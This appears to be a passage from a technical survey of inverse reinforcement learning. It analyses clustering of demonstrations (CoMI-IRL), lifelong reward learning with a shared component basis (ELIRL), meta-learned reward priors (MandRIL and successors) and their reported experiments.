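### Five simulated robots

Mone and colleagues used five environments in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Reacher has six goals, as does Pusher, in which an arm pushes a cylinder. Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah have three behaviours each: moving forwards, moving backwards and balancing. For each goal or behaviour, a separately trained expert supplied 100 demonstrations. Every method ran with five random seeds, and the table gives the average ARI. K-means and Ess-InfoGAIL were given the correct number of groups. "Graph alone" means graph clustering without the learned encoder.

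| Environment | K-means | Graph alone | Ess-InfoGAIL | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Pusher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Walker2d | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

In Pusher and Hopper the behaviours are so distinct that k-means separates them perfectly, so only the other three environments can show a benefit from the encoder. Ess-InfoGAIL's performance also depends heavily on the number of codes. In Hopper, its ARI fell from 1.00 with three codes to 0.36 with six and 0.13 with twelve.

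The comparison somewhat disadvantages Ess-InfoGAIL. Mone and colleagues tuned the other methods by hand but kept Ess-InfoGAIL's published settings, even in Hopper and HalfCheetah, which were not among its original tests. All the behaviours were also equally common, so its main strength gave it no advantage. CoMI-IRL might struggle with rare behaviours. When it searches for unconnected groups, it links each demonstration to at least 15 others, so a behaviour with 15 or fewer demonstrations cannot form a group of its own.

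Task reward is the true reward that the learned policies earn, scaled so that the expert scores 1. The AIRL version of CoMI-IRL beat Ess-InfoGAIL with the correct number of codes by 2.4 standard deviations of the paired differences in Reacher, but by only 0.6 in Walker2d. In Pusher and Walker2d, its lead over the better version of graph clustering alone was not significant. Each method was tested only on the behaviours it had trained on, so merging some of them may not have lowered its score.

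EPIC compares the rewards directly. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and about 0.71 means no correlation. The next table uses GAIL or AIRL, whichever gave CoMI-IRL the lower distance.

| Environment | Graph alone | Ess-InfoGAIL | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Hopper | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Walker2d | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

CoMI-IRL's rewards were significantly closer to the true reward than Ess-InfoGAIL's on all four robots, but not significantly closer than those from graph clustering alone on any of them. Even in Walker2d, where the encoder raised ARI from 0.45 to 0.81, the rewards were hardly better. On these robots, the results favour clustering before learning rewards, but they give little evidence that the learned encoder improves the rewards. The GAIL version had the lower distance in HalfCheetah and Walker2d,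 perhaps because imitation was imperfect and the discriminator still held some information.

### Twelve clusters for six goals

In Reacher, CoMI-IRL found twelve clusters, two for each of the six goals. The arm can reach the same point with its elbow bent either way, and each bend had its own cluster. Splitting six groups of 100 into twelve pure groups of 50 would give an NMI of 0.84 and an ARI of 0.62, almost exactly the reported 0.84 and 0.63. So CoMI-IRL hardly ever mixed up two goals, and its modest ARI comes from splitting each goal in two.

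Mone and colleagues see this as a discovery about the data. Their policies each keep reliably to one bend, so a user can choose between them, whereas Ess-InfoGAIL usually settled on one bend per goal, leaving the user no choice. But the bend may not be a strategy, because in Fu and colleagues' version of the task, which the 2026 experiments follow, the elbow starts at a random angle to either side. An expert that kept its starting bend would produce the same two clusters while pursuing one reward. The bend also persists throughout a movement, and the segment losses favour features that persist.

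The split made the learned rewards less accurate. The true reward depends only on the distance from fingertip to target, but a reward learned from one bend also penalises the other. Individually, the AIRL rewards had an EPIC distance of 0.71, no better than an unrelated reward and worse than Ess-InfoGAIL's 0.62. Taking the higher of the two rewards for each goal cut the distance to 0.54, the best result in Reacher. But CoMI-IRL does not identify which clusters share a goal, so someone has to supply the pairs.

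More clusters also require more computation. The reported 30 minutes for Reacher includes only one of the twelve AIRL or GAIL runs, on the grounds that they can run in parallel. Running them one after another would bring the total to about three hours, compared with 41 minutes for Ess-InfoGAIL with six codes.

### Adding behaviours later

Because each cluster has its own reward, CoMI-IRL can add new behaviours without relearning the old rewards. It retrains the encoder on old and new demonstrations together, with a penalty for moving the old vectors, and then clusters the old demonstrations again, aiming for the same number of groups as before. New demonstrations close enough to an old cluster's centre join that cluster and reuse its reward. The rest form new clusters, each with a new reward.

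Mone and colleagues held back half the goals in Reacher and Pusher, and one of the three behaviours in each of the other tasks. After the update, the method found the expected twelve clusters in Reacher and six in Pusher, but four or five in the other tasks instead of three. The update added only new behaviours, so the test did not show whether another demonstration of an old behaviour would join its existing cluster. With the published settings for Reacher and Pusher, such a demonstration must lie within a tenth of the cluster's radius to join, so many might start new clusters.

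### Grouping by reward or by movement

One reason to group by movement is that it makes failures easier to trace. When clustering and reward learning depend on each other, a poor result in either spoils the other, and it is hard to tell which failed first. With CoMI-IRL, a researcher can inspect the clusters before learning any rewards.

But different movements can serve the same goal, and separating them then leaves less evidence about that goal. In Ramponi and colleagues' puddle world, two groups of experts avoided the puddles by different routes, and the method could not recover their shared reward from one group's data until it added the other's. A method that clusters by movement would probably have separated the two groups.

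Similar movements can also serve different goals. Suppose two walks of 100 steps differ only at one fork, where the first walker's choice has probability 0.9 under one reward and 0.1 under another. The shared steps cancel in EM, so the fork alone gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the first reward for that walker. An encoder that condenses the whole walk may produce nearly identical representations of the two.

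The five MuJoCo environments hardly test either problem. Each goal had one expert with its own way of moving, so sorting by movement and sorting by goal produced the same groups everywhere except in Reacher. A harder benchmark would include several experts who pursue the same goal in different styles, and others who move alike while pursuing different goals. Mone and colleagues suggest using the relationships between clusters to avoid learning every reward independently, which would bring their method closer to those that explicitly split a reward into goal and style.

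## Learning tasks one after another (from 2018)

*Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton, 2018) introduced lifelong IRL, in which tasks arrive in sequence, each with its own demonstrations. The learner does not know how many tasks will come or in what order, and it may have to perform any earlier task at any time. The paper uses two household chores as an example, loading the dishwasher and setting the table. A robot might learn to load the dishwasher first and set the table later, and its owner will not want to demonstrate the dishwasher again. Both chores involve handling plates without breaking them, so learning either could help with the other.

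*Model-based Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Exploration* (2022) defines forward transfer as the effect of learning one task on performance in later tasks, and backward transfer as the effect on performance in earlier ones. Mendez and colleagues call backward transfer "reverse transfer". When it is negative, the learner is forgetting. *t-DGR* (2024) treats catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills while training on a new task, as the main problem in learning to imitate tasks in sequence.

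Earlier multi-task IRL methods mostly handled tasks as a batch. According to Mendez and colleagues, the clustering methods could use their clusters to learn a new task's reward quickly, but had no rule for updating the clusters afterwards. A 2013 method by Tanwani and Billard started its search for each new expert's reward from the rewards it already had, but did not optimise performance across all the tasks.

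### Rewards built from shared components

Mendez and colleagues' algorithm, ELIRL, writes the weights of task i's linear reward as

θᵢ = L sᵢ

The matrix L has one row for each of the d features and one column for each of k components. Each column is a list of reward weights, so L is a reward basis. The k numbers in sᵢ give the amount of each component in task i. ELIRL refines L as tasks arrive, whereas later methods fit a basis to all agents at once.

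After N tasks, the learner would ideally choose L to minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ min over sᵢ { −(1/nᵢ) Σ log P(τ|Lsᵢ) + μ‖sᵢ‖₁ } + λ‖L‖²

Here P is the 2008 maximum entropy formula and nᵢ is the number of demonstrations of task i. The penalty ‖sᵢ‖₁ sums the absolute values of the coefficients and pushes small ones to exactly zero, so each task uses only a few components. The penalty ‖L‖² sums the squared entries of L and keeps them small.

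These penalties act as a shared prior over rewards. Gleave and Habryka's penalty, from the same year, pulls every task's reward towards one average. ELIRL's penalty lets the rewards differ widely as long as the same few components can express them.

Minimising this objective directly is impractical in a lifelong setting. To evaluate a single candidate for L, the learner would have to refit every sᵢ, using all the old demonstrations and solving new planning problems for every old task.

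### A quadratic in place of old demonstrations

ELIRL avoids this with an approximation from Ruvolo and Eaton (2013), in *ELLA*, a lifelong-learning algorithm for prediction tasks such as detecting land mines from radar data. Let αᵢ be the weights that maximum entropy IRL finds from task i's demonstrations alone. Close to αᵢ, the loss is roughly quadratic, so ELIRL replaces the likelihood term with

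(αᵢ − Lsᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (αᵢ − Lsᵢ)

There is no linear term because the slope is zero at the minimum. Hᵢ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at αᵢ, and it measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from αᵢ in each direction. (A second-order expansion has a factor of ½ here. ELLA keeps it and ELIRL drops it, which has the same effect as halving both penalties.)

For maximum entropy IRL, the Hessian is the covariance of the feature totals φ(τ) over the trajectories that the fitted model predicts:

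Hᵢ = E[φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ] − E[φ(τ)] E[φ(τ)]ᵀ

If those trajectories vary a lot in how long they stay in the left lane, Hᵢ is large for that feature, and the shared components must reproduce its weight closely. If a feature's total is the same in every trajectory, Hᵢ is zero for that feature. No behaviour could have revealed its weight, so the value can come from the shared components.

When a new task arrives, ELIRL takes four steps:

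1. Run maximum entropy IRL on the new demonstrations to get αᵢ.
2. Plan with αᵢ, sample trajectories from the resulting policy, and use the covariance of their feature totals as Hᵢ.
3. Keep L fixed and find the sᵢ that minimises the quadratic plus μ‖sᵢ‖₁.
4. Keep all the task vectors fixed and solve these linear equations for L:

λL + (1/N) Σ HᵢLsᵢsᵢᵀ = (1/N) Σ Hᵢαᵢsᵢᵀ

The learner stores both sums as running totals and adds one term to each when a task arrives. It can therefore discard the old demonstrations, and the time per task does not grow with the number of tasks.

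Changing L also changes the reward Lsᵢ of every earlier task, which can make it better or worse. To limit any harm, Mendez and colleagues added an optional step in which the learner repeats step 3 for an old task, using the current L, before performing it. This takes almost no time, but the learner must keep αᵢ and Hᵢ for every task, so its memory use grows with the number of tasks. With 217 features, each Hᵢ has about 47,000 entries.

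Ruvolo and Eaton proved that L changes less with each new task, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. It approaches a point where the slope of the expected cost is zero, which need not be the best basis. The proof assumes that tasks come independently from one fixed distribution, which would not hold for a household with changing needs. It also assumes that each task determines its coefficients uniquely, which can fail in IRL when two components differ only in a feature that the task does not reveal.

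### Two components and a third driver

Suppose a driving reward has four features: the gap to the car ahead, the gap to the car behind, being in the left lane, and speed. The component "avoid collisions" has a weight of 1 on each gap, and "keep left" has a weight of 1 on the left lane. The first driver cares only about avoiding collisions, with s₁ = (2, 0), and the second cares only about keeping left, with s₂ = (0, 2).

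For a third driver, maximum entropy IRL alone gives weights of 2 for the gap ahead, 0 for the gap behind and 2 for the left lane. Few cars came up behind this driver, so the Hessian's entry for that gap is only 1, compared with 9 for the gap ahead and 10 for the lane. With μ = 2 and no covariance between features, the collision coefficient c minimises

9(2 − c)² + (0 − c)² + 2c

The answer is 1.7, and the lane coefficient, calculated the same way, is 1.9. The third driver's reward therefore has a weight of 1.7 on the gap behind, although the separate estimate was zero. This is forward transfer. The component combines the two gaps, so good evidence about one makes up for poor evidence about the other. The weight would be wrong for a driver who really does not mind being followed closely, just as a shared prior gives wrong estimates for unusual people.

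Now suppose the third driver also puts a weight of 2 on speed. Neither component contains speed, so step 3 leaves it out, and step 4 then has to change the components. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the penalties, let every feature count equally and set s₃ = (2, 2). If the two components gain speed weights u and v, the squared error in speed over the three drivers is

(2u)² + (2v)² + (2 − 2u − 2v)²

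This is smallest when u and v are both 1/3. The third driver's reward then has a speed weight of 1.33 instead of 2, and the first two drivers each get a speed weight of 0.67, although they did not care about speed. Refitting the first two drivers' task vectors lowers their speed weight only to 0.57. A third component for speed would fit all three drivers exactly, but the researcher fixes the number of components, k, in advance.

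### Coloured objects and highway drivers

Mendez and colleagues tested ELIRL on two simulated domains with 100 tasks each. Objectworld is a 32×32 grid of coloured objects, each giving a constant reward or penalty within the surrounding 5×5 cells. In each task, two to four of the five colours have random values between −10 and 5. In the highway domain, every driver has a favourite lane (left or right) and a favourite speed (the second or fourth of four), and the strength of each preference is random.

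The demonstrations were 16 steps long and came from optimal policies, although 30% of actions had a random outcome. The baselines were maximum entropy IRL, trained on each task separately, and GPIRL, a single-task method that uses Gaussian processes to learn non-linear rewards.

| | Objectworld | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 217 | 71 |
| Demonstrations per task | 32 | 256 |
| Seconds per task, maximum entropy IRL | 16.6 | 18.3 |
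| Seconds per task, ELIRL | 17.1 | 21.4 |
| Seconds per task, GPIRL | 1,008 | 392 |

Mendez and colleagues trained L on between 10 and 100 tasks, then scored the rewards for all 100, each in a new random layout. They measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards after standardising both, and the expected value difference. The paper gives both scores only as plots. Once L had been trained on enough tasks, ELIRL had lower errors on both scores than maximum entropy IRL run separately on each task, and its errors kept falling as tasks were added. With re-optimised task vectors, ELIRL also beat GPIRL.

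The highway test suited ELIRL because every driver's reward is an exact mixture of four components, two lanes and two speeds. The experiment shows that sharing components makes the learned rewards more accurate for a given amount of data. It did not measure whether ELIRL needs fewer demonstrations, which was the original motivation, because every method received the same number.

In Objectworld, Mendez and colleagues hoped each component would represent one colour. One of the components they show responds to orange alone, but another combines green with yellow, and a third combines green, blue and yellow.

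In a smaller test on 30 tasks in an 8×8 grid, with five demonstrations per task, ELIRL inferred more accurate rewards than Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' EM method. It took 1.1 seconds per task, compared with 1,239 seconds for EM. The difference in accuracy is less informative than the difference in time, because EM assumes that many demonstrations share a few rewards, and each task in this test had its own random reward.

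### Whether later tasks improve earlier ones

Mendez and colleagues measured reverse transfer by comparing the error in each task's reward when ELIRL first learned it with the error after all 100 tasks, averaged over 20 random orders. Learning later tasks generally improved the rewards for earlier ones in both domains, but with the original task vectors, the rewards for some of the earliest tasks got worse. Re-optimising the vectors reduced this interference and made the improvements considerably larger.

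Some of the improvement may only make up for a poor initial reward. ELIRL beat separate IRL only after enough tasks, so early tasks may have received worse rewards from a basis learned on few tasks than they would have from their own demonstrations alone. Comparing the final and initial rewards for those tasks would then overstate the benefit of sharing. Comparing against separate maximum entropy IRL avoids this problem, and the re-optimised version also did better in that comparison.

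Forgetting is easier to control in ELIRL than in a neural network whose training on a new task overwrites the old weights. The running totals keep a summary of every old task, and step 4 minimises the average error over all of them. A learner that stores αᵢ for re-optimisation can also return to a task's separate solution whenever the shared components fit that task badly.

### Tasks with different features

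In its basic form, ELIRL needs the same features in every task, though not the same states. For tasks with different features, Mendez and colleagues borrowed a method that Bou Ammar, Eaton and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomous Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer in Lifelong Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, had developed for policies. It divides the tasks into groups that share a feature list and gives each group g a matrix Ψ_g:

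θᵢ = Ψ_g L sᵢ

Ψ_g is a d_g × d matrix that maps the shared components to the d_g features of group g. The learner estimates Ψ_g along with L and the task vectors, with a penalty on the size of Ψ_g, so nobody has to specify which features correspond.

The test used 40 versions of Objectworld, with grids from 5 to 24 cells wide and three or five outer colours. Each version had ten tasks, with 16 demonstrations per task. Sharing components across versions gave more accurate rewards than sharing them only within each version. All the versions have the same kind of objects and rewards, so transferring between them is much easier than transferring between driving and housework, for example.

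### Objections from the reviewers

The published NeurIPS reviews of *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) focus first on how much of the method was new. One reviewer wrote that the derivation "basically mirrors" that of ELLA, and pointed out that PG-ELLA had already extended ELLA to learning policies. Another called ELIRL a fairly straightforward combination of existing ideas but recommended a weak accept. The published paper acknowledges that it builds on ELLA, and it also cites PG-ELLA, which the reviewed version did not cite. It mainly adds the Hessian for maximum entropy IRL, the re-optimisation step and evidence that the approach works for rewards.

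According to Mendez and colleagues, ELIRL inherits ELLA's guarantees, but these apply to the quadratic objective, not the original likelihood. Ruvolo and Eaton found that ELLA reached at least 97% of the accuracy of a method that trained on all tasks together, and was over 1,000 times faster. Mendez and colleagues cite such results from other fields, but did not compare ELIRL with solving its joint objective directly.

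A reviewer also noted that ELIRL must know the dynamics to compute the policy in step 2. Maximum entropy IRL already needs them in step 1. Mendez and colleagues answered that other single-task methods can replace maximum entropy IRL, and they demonstrated this on 50 navigation tasks with continuous states. ELIRL again beat its single-task counterpart after enough tasks. But the replacement they used works only in deterministic environments and uses the derivatives of a path's reward with respect to the actions. These derivatives depend on where each action leads, so the learner still needs the dynamics.

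Another objection concerned conflicting tasks. For example, dropping an object is bad when carrying a tray but right when putting rubbish in a bin. ELIRL can handle this when the two are separate tasks, because a component's coefficient can be positive in one and negative in the other. Objectworld already includes such conflicts, since a colour may be good in one task and bad in the next. If both situations occur within one task, the features must distinguish the bin from the floor, because the coefficients cannot make up for a missing feature.

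The reviewer who raised this also doubted that people would supply 32 or 256 demonstrations for each of dozens of tasks. Mendez and colleagues used only simulated demonstrations and left human data for future work. They chose k using their knowledge of the domains and did not report its value, although a reviewer had asked for it.

### Fitting each task alone first

PG-ELLA first solves each new task in isolation, so what it learned from earlier tasks cannot help with that step. Mendez, Wang and Eaton (2020) identified this weakness in *Lifelong Policy Gradient Learning of Factored Policies for Faster Training Without Forgetting*, and ELIRL shares it.

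In IRL, this matters most when demonstrations are few. In the earlier case of three walks that all go left, the likelihood keeps rising with d, the extra value of going left, so step 1 has no finite answer. If it stops at d = 5, the Hessian is only 0.0066, because the fitted model almost never goes right. Replacing d = 5 with d = 0, which makes the walker indifferent, adds 25 × 0.0066 = 0.17 to the quadratic, while the true loss per walk rises by 0.69. If step 1 stops at d = 10, the increase in the quadratic falls to 0.005. The longer step 1 runs, the less the quadratic penalizes shared components that don't reproduce a choice the walker made every time. A penalty on large weights in step 1 would limit the problem.

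The 2020 method avoids the separate fit by searching for the task vector directly with the current L, so it learns k numbers instead of d. It expands the loss around Lsᵢ and keeps the linear term because Lsᵢ is no longer the minimum of the task's loss. During the first k tasks, it adds a new component to capture what the existing ones cannot express. ELIRL's experiments instead used the separate solutions to the first k tasks as the starting components, some of which may be redundant. The same changes look feasible for rewards, but there seems to be no published IRL version.

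### Few successors

By late 2026, lifelong IRL had attracted little direct follow-up. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) cites ELIRL but relies on a growing set of strategies. CoMI-IRL can add behaviours later, but the rewards it has already inferred do not make new ones easier to infer.

Most related methods learn skills in sequence without inferring rewards. *Lifelong Robotic Reinforcement Learning by Retaining Experiences* (2021) assumes the robot already has each task's reward function and mentions IRL as one way to obtain it. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) stores demonstrations and uses the most relevant one to guide exploration in each new task. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) trains robot controllers to copy demonstrated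 actions, one task after another.

*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) comes closer to lifelong IRL. Its agent learns a reward that tracks progress on a task, and its training discourages overconfident rewards for behaviour unlike an expert's. To protect old skills, it replays a selection of stored data and penalises changes to important network weights. On two sets of benchmark tasks, it forgot less and learned faster than the main baselines, and outperformed an idealised agent with perfect memory. These results concern the agent's skills, so the 2018 simulations still seem to be the main evidence on whether a later task makes an earlier task's inferred reward more accurate.

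## Learning a starting point for reward inference (from 2018)

A lifelong learner has to do well on every task it has seen, whereas a meta-IRL learner uses earlier tasks only to prepare for a new one. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) took the meta-IRL approach in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first released in 2018. Their method, MandRIL, was designed to infer rewards from images using a few demonstrations. A neural network can fit a few demonstrations in many ways, most of which fail in other situations. Earlier researchers had mostly avoided this problem by choosing a short list of relevant features by hand. Xu and colleagues instead used other tasks to narrow down the possible rewards. For example, a home robot's errands have different destinations, but all of them involve avoiding obstacles and keeping a reasonable distance from people.

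The learner first practises inferring rewards on a set of meta-training tasks. It then has to infer the reward for each task in a separate meta-test set from one or a few demonstrations. Xu and colleagues assumed that both sets come from the same distribution of tasks.

### Model-agnostic meta-learning

MandRIL builds on model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017. MAML looks for starting parameters θ from which a small amount of training on a new task gives good results. It splits each meta-training task's data into a training part and a held-out part, and takes a gradient step of size α on the training part:

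φᵢ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ,train(θ)

It then chooses θ to minimise the held-out loss after that step, added up over tasks:

Σᵢ Lᵢ,held-out(φᵢ)

If the loss were measured at θ instead of φᵢ, the result would be a single compromise for all the tasks, as with pooling.

Suppose the left path at Ann and Ben's fork is worth ab more than the right, where a and b are learned parameters. Whenever b is 0, the model makes the same 50% prediction as pooling, so pooled training does not favour any particular value of a. But a determines how quickly the learner adapts. Starting from b = 0, one gradient step of size 0.1 on a single walk by Ann raises b to 0.05a. The predicted chance that Ann goes left then rises to only 51% if a is 1, but to 86% if a is 6. MAML increases a because this makes held-out walks by the same person more probable after the step.

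### Carrying the gradient through planning

In MandRIL, the loss is the negative log-likelihood from maximum entropy IRL, and a network r_θ gives the reward. The gradient again compares expected with demonstrated behaviour, but it counts visits instead of feature totals:

∇L(θ) = Σ ( E[μ(s,a)] − μ_D(s,a) ) ∇r_θ(s,a)

summed over states and actions. Here μ_D(s,a) is how often the average demonstration takes action a in state s, and E[μ(s,a)] is how often the soft-optimal policy for the current reward would do so.

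One round of meta-training has four steps:

1. Sample a batch of tasks and a few demonstrations of each.
2. For each task, plan with r_θ to get the expected visits, and take the gradient step to φᵢ.
3. Plan again with the adapted reward, and compare its expected visits with the held-out demonstrations.
4. Calculate how a small change in θ would have changed the held-out loss, and update θ.

The last step is the hard one. Changing θ changes the starting reward, and therefore the plan, the expected visits and the gradient step itself. By the chain rule, the gradient for one task is

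(I − αH) ∇Lᵢ,held-out(φᵢ)

where I is the identity matrix and H holds the second derivatives of the training loss at θ. For a linear reward, H is the covariance of feature totals that ELIRL also uses. A neural network adds a term for its own curvature.

Computing H requires the derivative of expected visits with respect to the reward. In a deterministic environment, this derivative is the covariance of the visit counts over the trajectories predicted under the current reward. For example, if two paths are equally likely, adding 0.1 to the reward of one raises its expected visits by about 0.025 and lowers the other's by the same amount. Xu and colleagues derive the full covariance in an appendix, but the formula in their main text keeps only the diagonal, which leaves out the effect on the other path.

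### Few gradient steps as a prior

A few small steps cannot take the reward far from θ, so the starting point works somewhat like a shared prior. Xu and colleagues cite Grant and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that when the loss is quadratic, stopping gradient descent early gives exactly the most probable parameters under a normal prior centred on θ. The width of the prior depends on the step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss.

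In the earlier mud example, a population mean of 2 and an estimate of 0 from one walk gave a posterior mean of 1.6. Gradient descent from 2 with a step size of 0.2 also reaches 1.6 after one step. Two steps give 1.28, the same as the posterior mean under a wider prior, with variance 0.56 instead of 0.25. After 20 steps the estimate is 0.02, so the starting point hardly matters.

With 36 walks averaging 0, the posterior mean fell to 0.2, but one step of MandRIL would still end at 1.6 because MandRIL averages over the demonstrations when it computes the gradient. The learner needs more steps when it has more demonstrations, and the researcher has to decide how many. Xu and colleagues found that performance kept improving with up to 20 steps on a new task, even when they had meta-trained with only one.

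According to "Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning", treating the learned starting point as a prior is a coarse approximation for a neural network, and the adapted reward is unlikely to be the most probable one. The paper's method, MandRIL, also returns a single reward with no measure of uncertainty.

### Maps seen from above

Xu and colleagues' first test, SpriteWorld, used aerial images of 80 by 80 pixels, each covering a grid of 400 cells. Each map had terrain such as grass and dirt, and three objects from the game *StarCraft*. One object was the goal and the other two were obstacles. The agent lost 8 points for an obstacle, 2 for a grass cell and 1 for a dirt cell. The network had to turn the pixels into a reward for each cell.

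Drawing three objects from a pool of 100 allows 161,700 combinations, and Xu and colleagues meta-trained on 1,000 maps. For each of 32 test tasks, they gave the learner demonstrations on one map and scored the inferred reward on another with the same objects in different places. Memorising the demonstrated path would not help. They compared MandRIL with three main alternatives:

- training a new reward network from scratch on each task
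- fine-tuning a network that had followed the average gradient of all the meta-training tasks
- giving a network the demonstrations as an extra input, so that it adapts without any gradient steps.

With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL had a substantially lower expected value difference than the alternatives, even on objects absent from meta-training. Training from scratch caught up at about 20 demonstrations. The networks that took demonstrations as input did well on the demonstrated map but poorly on the rearranged one. Fine-tuning the average network was worse than starting from random weights. Both approaches used the same earlier tasks and only MandRIL benefited, which supports the change of aim.

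Xu and colleagues used the true reward to compute the optimal policy and its expected visits for each of the 1,000 meta-training tasks. The experiment shows that a new task needs few demonstrations, but it does not show how many the earlier tasks would need if their rewards were unknown.

### Errands in simulated houses

The second test took place in simulated houses. The agent's panoramic view came with an object label for every pixel, so the network did not have to learn to recognize objects. "Navigation" tasks required the agent to reach an object or a room, and "pick" tasks required it to fetch an object and take it somewhere else. Xu and colleagues meta-trained on 1,004 tasks, then tested on 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 in new houses, with five demonstrations each. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

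| Method | Pick, same houses | Navigation, same houses | Pick, new houses | Navigation, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrated actions | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| Fine-tuned average reward | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| MandRIL before adapting | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

MandRIL's starting reward was nearly useless for pick tasks, but a few gradient steps made it the best reward in the comparison. MandRIL beat training from scratch by 8 to 10 percentage points on pick tasks but by only 1 to 3 on navigation. Training from scratch was a strong baseline because planning requires a reward for every state, so the network processes every view in the house, about 2,258 images on average.

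The paper also reports overall success rates for MandRIL of 77.3% in the same houses and 82.6% in new ones, but these do not fit the figures in the table. The other methods' results imply that navigation made up about half the tasks in the same houses and two thirds in new ones. With that mix, MandRIL's overall rates would be about 72% and 80%, and its lead over training from scratch would be about 6 points instead of 12 in the same houses and 3 instead of 6 in new ones.

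### Replacing the planner with a simulator

MandRIL needs known dynamics and a lot of planning. With 16 tasks in a batch, as in SpriteWorld, one update of the starting point requires solving at least 32 planning problems, and each gradient step on a new task requires solving another. Xu and colleagues left unknown dynamics to future work.

Adversarial IRL needs only a simulator, but Gleave and Habryka had already failed to get a meta-learned version to work on their harder car task. Wang, Li and Chan (2021), in *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*, had more success with lane changes. The learner had to choose a gap in the next lane and decide when to move into it. Both the discriminator, which contains the reward, and the policy had learned starting points. After training on each of N tasks, the algorithm updates the shared discriminator weights ω much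 as Gleave and Habryka's did, using the tasks' weights ωᵢ and no second derivatives:

ω ← ω + β (1/N) Σ (ωᵢ − ω)

It updates the policy in the same way, with a smaller β.

Wang and colleagues meta-trained on simulated conservative and neutral driving, with 3,000 demonstrations of each, then adapted to aggressive driving using 5 to 50 demonstrations. About ten were enough for good performance. The adapted policy's distribution of top speeds differed from the expert's by 0.08, compared with 0.18 for a fine-tuned ordinary model and 0.27 for adversarial IRL from scratch. The adapted policy was also closest to the expert in acceleration, braking and lowest speed.

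Aggressive driving lies beyond the two training styles, so the learner did more than interpolate between them. But the experiment used only two training tasks and one test task, all in the same simulator. The policy also had a learned starting point, so the reward may have contributed little to the improvement. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the adapted reward would work under different dynamics.

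Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the amount of planning so that a learner could infer a reward while the demonstrator was still acting. Their loss for each observed action, leaving out discounting, is

−log π_θ(a|s) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The penalty has the same form as Gleave and Habryka's, but meta-training chooses the centre θ̄ to help the learner predict further trajectories after seeing only one. After each observed step, the algorithm simulates how the demonstrator might continue, compares the completed trajectory with one simulated from the beginning, and updates the reward once. It also updates the policy once instead of solving the whole planning problem.

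Liu and Zhu tested this on simulated robots that had to keep to an unknown target speed. In HalfCheetah, the learned policy was close to the expert's after 400 of the demonstration's 1,000 steps, compared with more than 900 steps without the learned prior. The target speeds in the test were between 1.5 and 2.0, well inside the meta-training range of 0 to 3, and all the tasks had the same dynamics.

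### How similar the new task must be

Nobody had proved how well an adapted reward would do on a new task until Liu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave a bound. They define the distance d between two tasks by adding up the differences in how often the two experts visit each state and take each action. It is 0 for identical behaviour and 2 when there is no overlap. They compare behaviour because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. The adapted reward's loss on a new task exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

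ε + O( (1/m) Σ d(new, i) + d(new, average) )

The sum runs over the m training tasks, "average" is the experts' average behaviour, and ε measures how far the starting point is from the best one for the training tasks.

The bound is small only when the new task resembles all the training tasks. Suppose half the training experts behave one way and the other half completely differently. Even if a new expert behaves exactly like the first half, both distance terms are 1. The bound therefore guarantees little when tasks differ, which is when a learned starting point is most useful.

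Liu and Zhu's method also learns constraints, such as places the expert must avoid. They tested it on a drone that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, using 50 training tasks and one demonstration for each of ten new ones. The method succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 45% for MandRIL's approach, which has no separate constraints. Methods that learned constraints without meta-learning succeeded 62% of the time from scratch and 71% after ordinary pre-training on all the earlier demonstrations. Pre-training also helped on three simulated robots, but it had hurt in Xu and colleagues' tests. Its value probably depends on how much the tasks have in common.

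Gradient-based meta-IRL has remained a small field. In its survey of few-shot IRL, *Generalize and Guide* (2026) cites only Xu and colleagues for this approach, compared with three papers that infer a latent context.

### Starting points for preference comparisons

The same approach works with comparisons, in which a person says which of two outputs is better. Comparisons are often easier to provide than demonstrations, but each one ranks only the two options shown. In the usual model, the probability of preferring A to B is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so computing the gradient requires no planning or knowledge of the dynamics. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) used MAML to pre-train a reward model on ten simulated robot tasks. The model then learned most of six new tasks with a twentieth of the comparisons that an earlier method had used, not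 counting those for pre-training. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) learns a starting point from preferences in other languages when the target language has little data.

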